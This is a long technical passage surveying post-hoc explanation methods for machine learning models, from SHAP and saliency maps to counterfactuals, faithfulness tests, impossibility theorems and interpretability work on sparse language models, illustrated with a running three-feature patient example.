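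A feature can have a nonzero Shapley value even when other features are enough to determine the answer. For patient 101, a non-smoker with high blood pressure, independent sampling gives A (blood pressure) a score of +0.125, B (smoking) a score of −0.375 and C a score of 0. B = 0 is sufficient for the answer "no flag", so an abductive explanation would leave blood pressure out. SHAP includes it because high blood pressure makes a flag more likely when the tool hasn't yet fixed the patient's smoking status.

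### The dispute over absent features

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditional averages and used independent sampling only as an approximation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that independent sampling is correct and that the conditional definition is wrong. In its example, the model returns its first input feature and ignores the second, which is always a copy of the first. Conditional sampling gives the ignored copy a score of ¼ or −¼, while independent sampling gives it 0.

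Janzing and colleagues argue that the values entered into a program cause its output, however those values are related in the world outside. If someone types a new value for one input feature, the other inputs don't change to match it. Janzing and colleagues therefore measure the effect of the known inputs by setting them by hand and drawing the rest from their usual joint distribution. Changing medication in the example never alters the model's output, so on this view medication should get no credit.

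The objection to independent sampling is that it tests the model on impossible inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with handwritten digits. Independent sampling keeps some pixels from one digit and takes the rest from a different image, and the results don't look like any digit. A network's output for such an image may be almost arbitrary, yet it affects the scores.

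They also built a test in which the correct explanation was known. Each record had 20 noisy readings of one hidden value, but in outliers the first five readings followed the opposite value. A model called an isolation forest identified every outlier correctly. An explanation counted as correct if it gave those five readings the five highest scores. Independent sampling produced wrong explanations for about a quarter of outliers when there was little noise and about two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional sampling did so far less often.

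The result is slightly less damaging than it seems, because the correct answer came from how the researchers made the data, not from how the forest used the readings. But they found that the forest also treated many of the mixed records as outliers. The tool was therefore comparing the real outlier with artificial ones it had created, which is a fault in an explanation of why this record stood out.

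Frye and colleagues' other main argument concerns models that agree on the data but differ on other inputs. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The two networks gave the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. With independent sampling, the score for sex fell to zero in the adjusted network. With conditional sampling, the two networks had similar scores. The researchers consider this correct because both networks treat real people in almost the same way.

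The surrogate tree makes this argument easy to check because it follows the rule "C and B", while the model follows "A and B". For patient 111, conditional sampling gives the two the same scores, since they agree on every record and the tool tests no other inputs. Independent sampling gives the tree 0.375 for B, 0.375 for C and 0 for A. If blood pressure were a protected characteristic and medication a stand-in for it, independent sampling would make the tree appear not to depend on blood pressure. Conditional sampling would reveal the connection, but an auditor could not tell from the scores which of the two features the program used.

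So the two versions are suited to different questions. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reach this conclusion in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and recommend choosing a version by purpose. They ran an experiment for each purpose. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from a lending site to predict default. They replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the highest-scoring feature. The predicted risk fell much faster when the scores came from independent sampling.

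This is weaker evidence than it appears. In a linear model, the independent score of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average,

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

which is exactly how much the prediction changes when someone replaces the value with the average. The test could hardly have come out otherwise. Still, it makes the practical point that an applicant gains nothing by changing a feature the bank's model doesn't use.

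For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a response to a drug that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso and ranked the genes by their average scores. Conditional sampling found more of the 40 genes. A lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and conditional scores give some of the credit to the others, which may include the true cause. This helps a biologist who is deciding which genes to test next and isn't interested in the lasso itself.

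Independent sampling is more faithful in the running example because the rule is simple and applies to every possible patient. The choice is less clear for a large network with strongly correlated input features, because the network's behaviour on impossible inputs is formally part of its logic but may have nothing to do with how it handles real patients.

Both choices have problems. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists. If the tool divides the credit for patient 111 between A and B alone, each gets 0.375. Adding C to the list raises B to 5/12 and lowers A to 1/6, although the model and the patient are the same. A and C together then get 1/3, less than A received before. Two auditors could therefore report different scores for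 a sensitive feature because only one of them included a close substitute.

Readers may not be able to tell from the software's name which version they are looking at. Kumar and colleagues point out that Kernel SHAP is meant to compute conditional averages but computes independent ones. They classify the original Tree SHAP, a faster method for collections of trees, as conditional, but Frye and colleagues found that its scores were closer to the independent ones.

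Researchers still disagree. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, warns that ignoring strong dependence between features can lead to misleading conclusions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) sets out both positions and mainly uses conditional averages. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) divides each score into a part for the model and a part for the dependence between features, which would at least let a reader see where C's credit comes from. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and ask researchers to state theirs alongside the scores. Without those assumptions, a reader couldn't tell why medication has 0 in one report and 1/6 in another.

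### Gradients and saliency maps

A gradient method calculates how fast a model's output would change if each input feature changed slightly. For an image, it produces one number per pixel, and a saliency map colours the pixels by these numbers. The calculation works backwards through a neural network from the output to the input, so it needs access to the network's connections. It doesn't work on a decision tree, because the tree's output stays constant and then jumps as a feature changes.

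Suppose the example model computes its output as A × B and accepts values between 0 and 1. The gradient is then B for feature A, A for feature B, and 0 for C. For patient 111, the gradients are 1, 1 and 0. For patient 000, all three are 0, because changing either A or B slightly has no effect while the other stays at zero. A saliency map for this patient would be blank, although the patient has normal blood pressure and doesn't smoke, either of which is enough to prevent a flag.

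Integrated gradients avoid this problem by adding up the gradient along a straight path from a reference input x′ to the actual input x. Janzing and colleagues give the formula as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they explain the difference between two outputs, and changing the reference x′ can change them greatly. For patient 111, a reference of all zeros gives A and B ½ each. The average patient, with every feature at ½, gives them 0.375 each, the same as SHAP with independent sampling. If the reference is patient 101, the non-smoker with high blood pressure, B gets 1 and A gets 0, since the two patients differ only in smoking. C gets 0 in all three cases. All three sets of scores are correct, but each is for a different comparison, and an image coloured by score doesn't show which comparison the analyst chose.

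Rosenfeld and Richardson rate saliency maps low because they mark important parts of the input but don't explain the logic that connects those parts to the answer. A map could highlight a dog's ears without showing whether the network responded to their shape, their colour or the background between them.

Rosenfeld and Richardson consider partial dependence plots much clearer and more faithful. Such a plot shows the model's average output as one feature changes and the others keep their recorded values. In the example, the lines for A and B both rise from 0 to 0.5, and the line for C stays flat at 0.25. The average hides that blood pressure matters only for smokers. Drawing a separate line for each patient would show this, because the line for A would rise from 0 to 1 for every smoker and stay at 0 for every non-smoker. These plots also change one feature at a time, so they too can create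 impossible patients.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is the smallest change to an input that gives a different answer. For an input x, the tool looks for the x′ that minimises

D(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where D measures the size of the change. Rosenfeld and Richardson give the example of a model that rates a patient's risk of a heart attack as high. A tool could show which of the patient's measurements would have to change, and by how much, for the model to rate the risk as low.

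Counterfactuals have an advantage over scores because anyone who can run the model can check whether it gives a different answer for the altered record. For patient 111, two changes are tied for smallest. Changing B gives 101, a non-smoker with treated high blood pressure. Changing A gives 011, someone with normal blood pressure who still takes the medication, and no such patient appears in the records.

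A tool can exclude unrealistic patients by considering only patterns in the records, but this can make the explanation longer. For patient 000, the smallest change that produces a flag is to 110, which alters two features. The closest flagged pattern in the records is 111, so the restricted tool would report three changes, including medication, which the model doesn't use. So even without averaging, there is again a choice between using realistic inputs and describing the model's own rule.

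Counterfactuals also leave much out. Knowing that the model would not flag patient 111 if the patient did not smoke does not show how the model treats other smokers. It also does not show that quitting would lower the patient's real risk by as much as the model's output suggests, since the model only captures a pattern in past records.

### Prototypes

For one prediction, a prototype tool shows similar records that received the same answer. For a whole dataset, it searches for a small set of records that represent the rest. Rosenfeld and Richardson note that such examples are not meant to explain the model's logic.

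When a post-hoc tool explains a prediction by showing similar records, the result can look just like an explanation from k-nearest neighbours. In k-nearest neighbours, the similar records determine the answer, but a post-hoc tool may choose them by a measure of similarity that the model never uses. For example, a network might classify a tumour by its texture while the tool shows tumours of similar size, and a doctor could find the examples convincing even though the network didn't use size.

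For patient 111, the most similar record is another smoker with high blood pressure who takes medication and was flagged. This match is reassuring, but the two patients share every feature, so the reader can't tell which ones mattered. It helps to add patient 101, who differs only in smoking and was not flagged, because this shows that smoking matters. But no record differs from patient 111 only in blood pressure, so real examples alone can't separate the effect of blood pressure from that of medication.

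### Computing cost and trained explainers

Running the model many times for every explanation can be slow. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME took less than 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered inputs. Explaining a prediction by Inception, a large image network, took about 10 minutes.

An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's average output for every subset of the features, which means more than a million averages for 20 features. To reduce the computation, tools commonly sample only some of the orders in which features can become known. With 12 sampled orders of 20 features, a tool can finish in 241 runs of the model, but its scores contain random error.

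Conditional sampling adds more work, because the tool also has to estimate the likely values of the absent features given the known ones. One method trains a separate regression model for each subset of features to predict the black box's output from the known features alone. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) replaces these regressions with the pretrained network TabPFN, which predicts the average output for each subset without further training. The tool then calculates the Shapley values from these averages with the usual formula.

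In most of Olsen and Christensen's comparisons, TabPFN gave the most accurate results. Where another method was more accurate, the difference was usually small and TabPFN took a fraction of the time. In a simulation with eight normally distributed features, methods that assumed a normal distribution had an advantage, but they did notably worse when the researchers changed the distribution. TabPFN was strongest when the black box's output changed smoothly with its inputs. The researchers used only datasets with few features because the method still works through every subset of features.

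A more drastic solution is to train a network to predict the scores directly. The network learns from many records that a slower tool has already explained, then produces all the scores for a new record in one pass. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) calls such a network an amortized explainer, because the computation used for training is spread over all later explanations.

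An amortized explainer's errors can be hard to notice. In one example, a language model classified a lukewarm restaurant review as negative. A slow, accurate tool gave weight to the words "not amazing". The amortized explainer missed them and highlighted "Better than", which came from a compliment. Both tools produced the same kind of highlighted review, so a reader couldn't tell from the format which one to believe.

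Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore try to identify the records for which the fast network is likely to be wrong. They can train several copies of the network from different random starting points and measure how much their scores disagree, or train another network to predict the size of the error. If the fast explanation seems reliable, the method keeps it. Otherwise, it runs a sampling tool and combines the tool's scores with the network's. In the restaurant review, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.31 to 0.07 and restored the weight on "not amazing".

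The user chooses what share of records gets the fast explanation, and so can trade accuracy for speed. But several copies of a network can make the same mistake, especially if they all learned from the same inaccurate scores. The accuracy figures also measure only how closely the fast scores match the slow tool's. If the slow tool gives credit to a feature that the model doesn't use, an amortized explainer that closely matches it will do the same.

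## Tests of whether a separate tool reports what the model does

A wrong explanation from a post-hoc tool usually looks just like a right one, so readers can't judge the tool by its output. People usually don't know the correct explanation in advance either, so some tests check for failures that can be detected without it, such as an explanation that stays the same when the model changes.

### Randomizing the network

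In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should look very different from the original.

They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until the networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the images. The networks could do this only by memorizing the images, and they did no better than chance on new ones. Maps for these networks should therefore differ from maps for networks trained on the true labels.

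Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in a picture without using any model. Such a map might show someone debugging a bird classifier where the bird was, but not what the classifier had learned about birds.

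Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The bird remained visible in the map after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, although the signs of the scores changed almost at once. The bird remained visible partly because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between that pixel and a reference image. If the reference is black, every black pixel gets a score of zero in any network, so a white digit on a black background will show up in the map whatever the weights are.

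Failing these tests is much more informative than passing them. A tool that returned arbitrary numbers calculated from the weights would pass without explaining anything. Adebayo and colleagues recommend finding out which changes leave an explanation the same, and rejecting the tool for any task that depends on those changes. The same approach works for data in tables. SHAP with conditional sampling can't distinguish the example model from the surrogate tree, so it is unsuitable for finding out whether a program uses blood pressure or medication.

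*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, even a good map may look similar for two very different networks, because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this test, highlighting the right object for each network.

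This weakens the case for preferring one method to the other, but the original finding still stands. Guided backpropagation can distinguish two networks when the picture contains more than one object, but on ordinary pictures its maps may look just as convincing for a network that has learned nothing.

Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and finds that the maps change greatly when the weights are random. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but the test cannot establish that.

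### How often tools disagree

When two tools explain the same prediction differently, that is another sign of trouble. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used post-hoc tools. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one tool for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, but not about differences in the scores themselves, since 24 of the 25 thought that scores from different tools were not comparable.

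Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these answers. Four of them compare the k features with the largest scores:

- feature agreement is the share of these features that two tools have in common;
- rank agreement counts only those in the same position;
- sign agreement counts only those with the same sign;
- signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two compare how the tools order a set of features chosen by the user. One is a rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both tools put in the same order.

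Two tools can disagree on these measures without either being wrong. If the example model computes A × B, then for patient 101, a non-smoker with high blood pressure, the gradient is +1 for smoking (B) and 0 for the other features. SHAP with independent sampling gives smoking −0.375 and blood pressure +0.125. Both tools rank smoking first, so feature agreement for k = 1 is 1, but sign agreement is 0. The gradient is positive because smoking would raise the output, while the Shapley value is negative because not smoking keeps the output below average.

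Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods to models for tables, news texts and photographs. One model was a neural network trained to reproduce the risk ratings of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. For 10 of the 15 pairs of tools, the two tools' rankings of this network's input features were negatively correlated for some defendants.

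The gradient methods formed two groups. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. The two groups agreed poorly with each other, probably for the same reason as in the example. The first group measures the effect of a small change, and the second measures a contribution relative to a reference.

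Disagreement was worse for news texts, where most pairs of tools gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For photographs, it depended on whether the tools scored regions or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored regions, had a feature agreement of 0.95, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Some of these measures are hard to interpret because they don't correct for chance. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on the COMPAS data, which has only seven. Any two tools would share at least 60% of their top five, and two that chose at random would share 71% on average. A feature agreement of 0.7 would therefore be no better than chance.

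In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on if they saw a disagreement. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the tool's theory or publication date, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition.

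Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules for choosing a tool, five knew of no way to choose, and two suggested a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, represents 12 of these 14 people.

Choosing an explanation by intuition is particularly risky because people often want explanations to find out where a model departs from common sense. For example, LIME showed that a classifier of messages about religion relied on the word "Posting". A user who preferred a more plausible explanation would have rejected this one, although it was correct.

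### Tests with a known answer

When two tools disagree, researchers can tell which is wrong, if either is, only in a case where they know the correct explanation. Krishna and colleagues mention Liu and colleagues' 2021 synthetic benchmarks, which compare a tool's scores with the true importance of each feature. They add that the true importance is rarely available elsewhere.

Tests on synthetic data can also mislead, because a model may not learn the rule used to make the data. Suppose a researcher labels the four kinds of patient in the running example by the rule "A and B" and trains a model on them. The model may learn "C and B" instead. A tool that correctly reports medication would then score lower than one that wrongly reports blood pressure.

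Another test, called "remove and retrain", works on real data. The tester removes the features that a tool ranks highest, retrains the model and checks how much accuracy falls. Krishna and colleagues point out that users of post-hoc tools often have no access to the model, so they can't retrain it. Correlated features can also make the test misleading. If the tester removes blood pressure from the running example, the new model can use medication instead and still classify every recorded patient correctly. The result would suggest that blood pressure didn't matter, although the original model depended on it.

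The most direct way to get a correct answer about a model is to ask a narrow question and run the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, did this for networks trained on five tables and three sets of images. They changed one feature of a record by up to 10% of its range and measured the output. They then checked whether a tool's score could predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

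SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every comparison. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on the images. The image result matters less in practice because each feature was a single pixel, and few people need to know the effect of one pixel. The tabular results are more worrying because people use SHAP to decide which feature to change.

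### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the poor results of SHAP and integrated gradients were not just bad luck. Both methods have two properties that their supporters usually count as advantages. The scores φⱼ are complete if they add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a reference distribution μ:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ

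A tool's feature scores are linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use a different single feature, each feature gets the same score it would get if its function were the whole model.

The problem is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose a model predicts risk from age alone, and a tool compares a patient aged 50 with a reference patient aged 20. Completeness requires the score for age to equal the risk at 50 minus the risk at 20. In the three models below, the risk follows a straight line between the ages shown.

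| Model | Risk at 20 | Risk at 40 | Risk at 50 | Risk at 60 | Score for age at 50 | Effect of one more year at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | +20 points | None |
| Second | 30% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 0 | +2 points |
| Third | 50% | 10% | 30% | 50% | −20 points | +2 points |

In the first model, age gets a large score even though changing it by a few years would not affect the output. Age gets a score of zero in the second model, where each year does affect the output, and in the third its score has the wrong sign for the effect of a small change. Every score is correct as a comparison with the reference patient. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, since age must get these same scores if a model happens to use only age.

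The general theorem covers any two hypotheses about how the output responds to a feature near x, for instance that it rises or that it falls. Suppose an analyst has only the feature's score to go on. Let s₁ be the chance of a correct decision for the least favourable model that fits the first hypothesis, and s₂ the same for the second. Then

s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule for reading the scores has a better guarantee than a coin.

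The proof requires two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around x, and the reference distribution must include some values outside the range of changes the analyst cares about, such as the reference patient 30 years away in the age example. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in a given way near x and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

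The guarantee concerns the worst case, and a typical model could be easier to interpret. So Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. In the case they analysed, the score had the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the curves.

Several questions escape the result:

- If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly.
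- If the change is small enough, the gradient shows whether the output responds to it.
- If the analyst already knows that risk can only rise or only fall with age, the score against a younger reference patient shows which.
- If the question is how this patient's output differs from the average, completeness is exactly what the analyst needs.

The theorem doesn't directly cover SHAP with conditional sampling, which isn't linear in this sense because it can give credit to a copy that the model ignores. This exception matters little, since the two versions of SHAP are identical when the features are independent. The theorem also doesn't cover the running example, because its features take only two values.

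Instead of using the scores, an analyst can run the model on many altered records. With enough runs, this is certain to work if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels where an X-ray might have a watermark. Under such a limit, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful response to the watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features, but for one or two features there seems to be little reason to use SHAP instead.

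### When Shapley scores rank irrelevant features first

Other critics compare Shapley scores with abductive explanations, the smallest sets of features that guarantee a model's answer. A feature is relevant to a prediction if at least one abductive explanation includes it. Blood pressure is irrelevant in this sense for patient 101, although SHAP gives it a score of +0.125.

Such a small score may do harm, because relevant features don't always score higher. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, took all 65,536 possible rules for turning four yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no answer and calculated exact Shapley values for every combination of feature values. For 61.7% of the rules, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one combination.

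That percentage makes the problem sound more common than it is, because a rule counts if even one of its 16 possible inputs is a bad case. About 10% of the 1,048,576 combinations of rule and input had the wrong order. In decision trees that Huang and Marques-Silva trained on six public datasets, the share ranged from 3.1% to 59.4%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for rules with any number of input variables.

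The cause is easy to follow in a model with two features from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. If the first feature is 1, the output is always 1. If the first feature is 0, the output is 1.5 or −0.5, depending on whether the second feature is 1 or 0. Take the record in which both features are 1:

- With nothing known, the average output is 0.75.
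- With only the first feature known, it is 1.
- With only the second feature known, it is 1.25.
- With both known, it is 1.

The first feature raises the average by 0.25 if the tool reveals it first and lowers the average by 0.25 if revealed second, so the changes cancel and its score is 0. The second feature's score is 0.25. Yet the first feature alone guarantees the output, so changing the second would make no difference for this record.

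A defender of SHAP can reply that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so a difference between them isn't an error. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that people have justified Shapley values by saying that a feature with no influence on a prediction gets a score of zero. But "no influence" is ambiguous. In the original theory, it means that revealing the feature never changes the average, whatever else is known. The second feature does change the average when the first is unknown, so its score doesn't break that rule. The criticism is still a fair warning, because readers will probably take a score of zero to mean that the model could have made the same prediction without the feature.

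Huang and Marques-Silva also found that the SHAP software often ranks features differently from the exact Shapley values it estimates. In a test of 3,200 records, the two rankings matched for only 3.5%. Some of the differences may involve features with nearly equal scores, but for about 30% of the records, SHAP put more than eight pairs of features in the wrong order.

The proposed repair keeps Shapley's formula but changes the quantity it divides among the features. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) introduces several replacements for the average output. Later work adopts the one in which v(S) is 1 if the set of features S is sufficient for the answer and 0 otherwise.

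| A, B, C | Smallest sufficient sets | SHAP with independent sampling (A, B, C) | Corrected scores (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | A, or B | −0.125, −0.125, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | A | −0.375, +0.125, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | B | +0.125, −0.375, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | A and B together | +0.375, +0.375, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |

The corrected scores show at a glance which features the answer depends on. They have no sign, because a sufficient set of features stays sufficient when another feature's value is learned. Most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed wanted to know the sign. When the output is a number, the user also has to decide how large a change counts as a different answer.

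Computing time is another obstacle. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that for some models with fast algorithms for exact Shapley values, deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. A score that is zero only for irrelevant features, and for all of them, would show which features are relevant, so no fast algorithm can compute it for all such models unless every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm. *The Explanation Game* (2025) therefore works on practical ways to estimate the corrected scores.

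Checking sufficiency only on a sample of the model's answers avoids the hardest calculations, but it brings back the dispute over absent features. If the sample contains only the four recorded kinds of patient, smoking and medication together are sufficient for patient 111, because everyone on medication has high blood pressure. The corrected scores then become ⅔ for smoking and ⅙ each for blood pressure and medication, so medication again gets credit even though the model never uses it.

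### Rudin's dilemma

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects post-hoc tools for important decisions on more general grounds. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation of a black box can't match it perfectly. If the explanation's logic differs from the model's, it will mislead people in some cases. If the logic is the same, the explanation could make the predictions by itself and nobody would need the black box.

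The argument works well against surrogates of a whole model. A small tree that imitates a neural network either gives different outputs for some patients, and so misreports the network for them, or matches it for every patient and can replace it. Researchers have shown that someone can even deliberately build a model that popular tools such as LIME and SHAP misreport.

However, Rudin's two options leave out explanations that are true but incomplete. "The model never flags a non-smoker" is true of the example model and explains its answer for half of the possible patients, but it could not replace the model because it doesn't cover smokers. A counterfactual can also be accurate without being able to replace the model.

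A partial explanation is defensible only if its truth can be checked, by running the model or by a proof, and its omissions are harmless. Most saliency maps and lists of scores are too vague to check this way. An omission can do harm even when everything stated is true. For example, a list that includes a chest X-ray but leaves out the blood test that made the X-ray relevant could mislead a doctor.

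Rudin proposes using models that people can read instead, and she denies that they have to be less accurate. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues object in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) that many supposedly readable networks are only partly readable. For example, some networks use attention, a set of weights placed on intermediate results. People can inspect the weights, but if a black box has already mixed information from different words into those results, a large weight on one position doesn't necessarily mean that the word there was important.

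Madsen and colleagues suggest that post-hoc tools may be acceptable where people can verify the results in another way. In drug discovery, for example, a misleading explanation may waste an experiment, but the experiment will expose the mistake, whereas no such check protects a patient whose treatment depends on the explanation.

### Training the model to suit the tool

Most attempts to make post-hoc explanations more faithful improve the tool. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, change the model instead. Their method, ExpO, trains a neural network to make accurate predictions and to be easy for a tool such as LIME to explain. It minimises

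(1/N) Σ [L(f, xᵢ, yᵢ) + γR(f, xᵢ)]

where L is the usual prediction error and R measures how badly a straight line fits the network's output near record i. A larger γ gives more weight to the explanation. ExpO calculates R during training as follows:

1. Draw several altered records close to xᵢ.
2. Run the network on each of them.
3. Fit a linear model to the outputs.
4. Return the average squared error of the fit.

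A network can reduce this penalty by behaving more like a linear model around each record. It can still be strongly curved overall, since the line may differ from one record to the next. Fitting so many lines is slow when there are many features, so a faster version of the penalty alters one randomly chosen feature at a time.

Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on seven small regression datasets, a large set of songs and a set of hospital records. They measured how well explanations from LIME and a similar tool matched the networks' predictions near records held back from training. ExpO usually reduced the explanations' error by more than half, and the smallest reductions were around 25%. The networks predicted about as accurately as they did without ExpO, and more accurately on three of the regression tasks. In one house-price example, LIME gave noticeable weight to all 11 features for an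 ordinary network but to only 7 for the ExpO network.

They also tested whether people could use the explanations to change a model's prediction by altering the input. Participants needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with an ordinary one. This is better evidence than a measure of fit, because participants could succeed only if the explanations correctly predicted how the model would respond. However, the task was simplified and tested only the kind of small change that ExpO trains for.

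*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes a similar approach but trains the model so that different tools agree about it. This would spare users a difficult choice between tools, but agreement is a weaker goal than a good fit. In the running example, two tools that rely on conditional sampling could agree that medication matters, and both would be wrong about the model.

Training a model to suit a tool partly answers Rudin, because the explanation can become more accurate without becoming a replacement for the model. But it gives up the main advantage of a separate tool, which is that it can explain a model already in use. A hospital would have to train a new network to get the improved explanations, and they would not describe its current one.

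## The three sources applied to large language models

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces an answer one token at a time, each based on the prompt and the tokens already produced. It has billions of weights, too many for anyone to read through as they could a decision tree. It also has no fixed input features, since the tenth word of one prompt is unrelated to the tenth word of another. There is therefore no obvious equivalent to a list of the features that matter across a whole dataset.

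Unlike a decision tree, a language model can write about its own answers. An explanation from the learned model can therefore be either the model's structure, if researchers trained the model so that people can read it, or the text the model writes to explain its answers.

### Models with most of their connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the model's structure readable by forcing most of its weights to be zero. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

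Researchers tested sparse language models, in which most weights are zero, on 20 small tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could still do it when they froze everything else at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

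The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average, and the complete model did make mistakes on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because they used it to predict how the model would fail on inputs outside the original task.

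Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they seemed simple, and each took about a day's work. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, so the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models.

A circuit shows what a component does in one task, but the component may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore looked for descriptions of single weights that hold across all of a model's text:

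1. Set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change.
2. Have a language model write a short program, f, that picks out those places, such as words near "shouted" or "called".
3. Restore the weight only where f applies and measure how much of the effect disappears.
4. Repeat the measurement on new text.

The measure in the third step is

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / (CE_∅ − CE₀)

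CE is the model's average prediction error. The subscript 0 stands for the intact model, ∅ for the model without the weight, and f for the model with the weight restored where f applies. A description passes if the places where it applies account for at least 75% of the effect and all other places for at most 25%. It must also apply to at most half of the text, which excludes descriptions such as "everywhere".

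In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15.0% of the sampled nonzero weights passed reliably on new text. In the fairest comparison, between two models with the same architecture, both built for simple stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights have no short description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

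### Concept bottlenecks for text

A less drastic approach leaves most of the network unchanged and adds a layer of named concepts near the output. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) does this for text classifiers. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, 208 in total for one set of film reviews. A second program scores how well each review matches each concept. The network learns to reproduce these scores, and a linear layer predicts the class from them.

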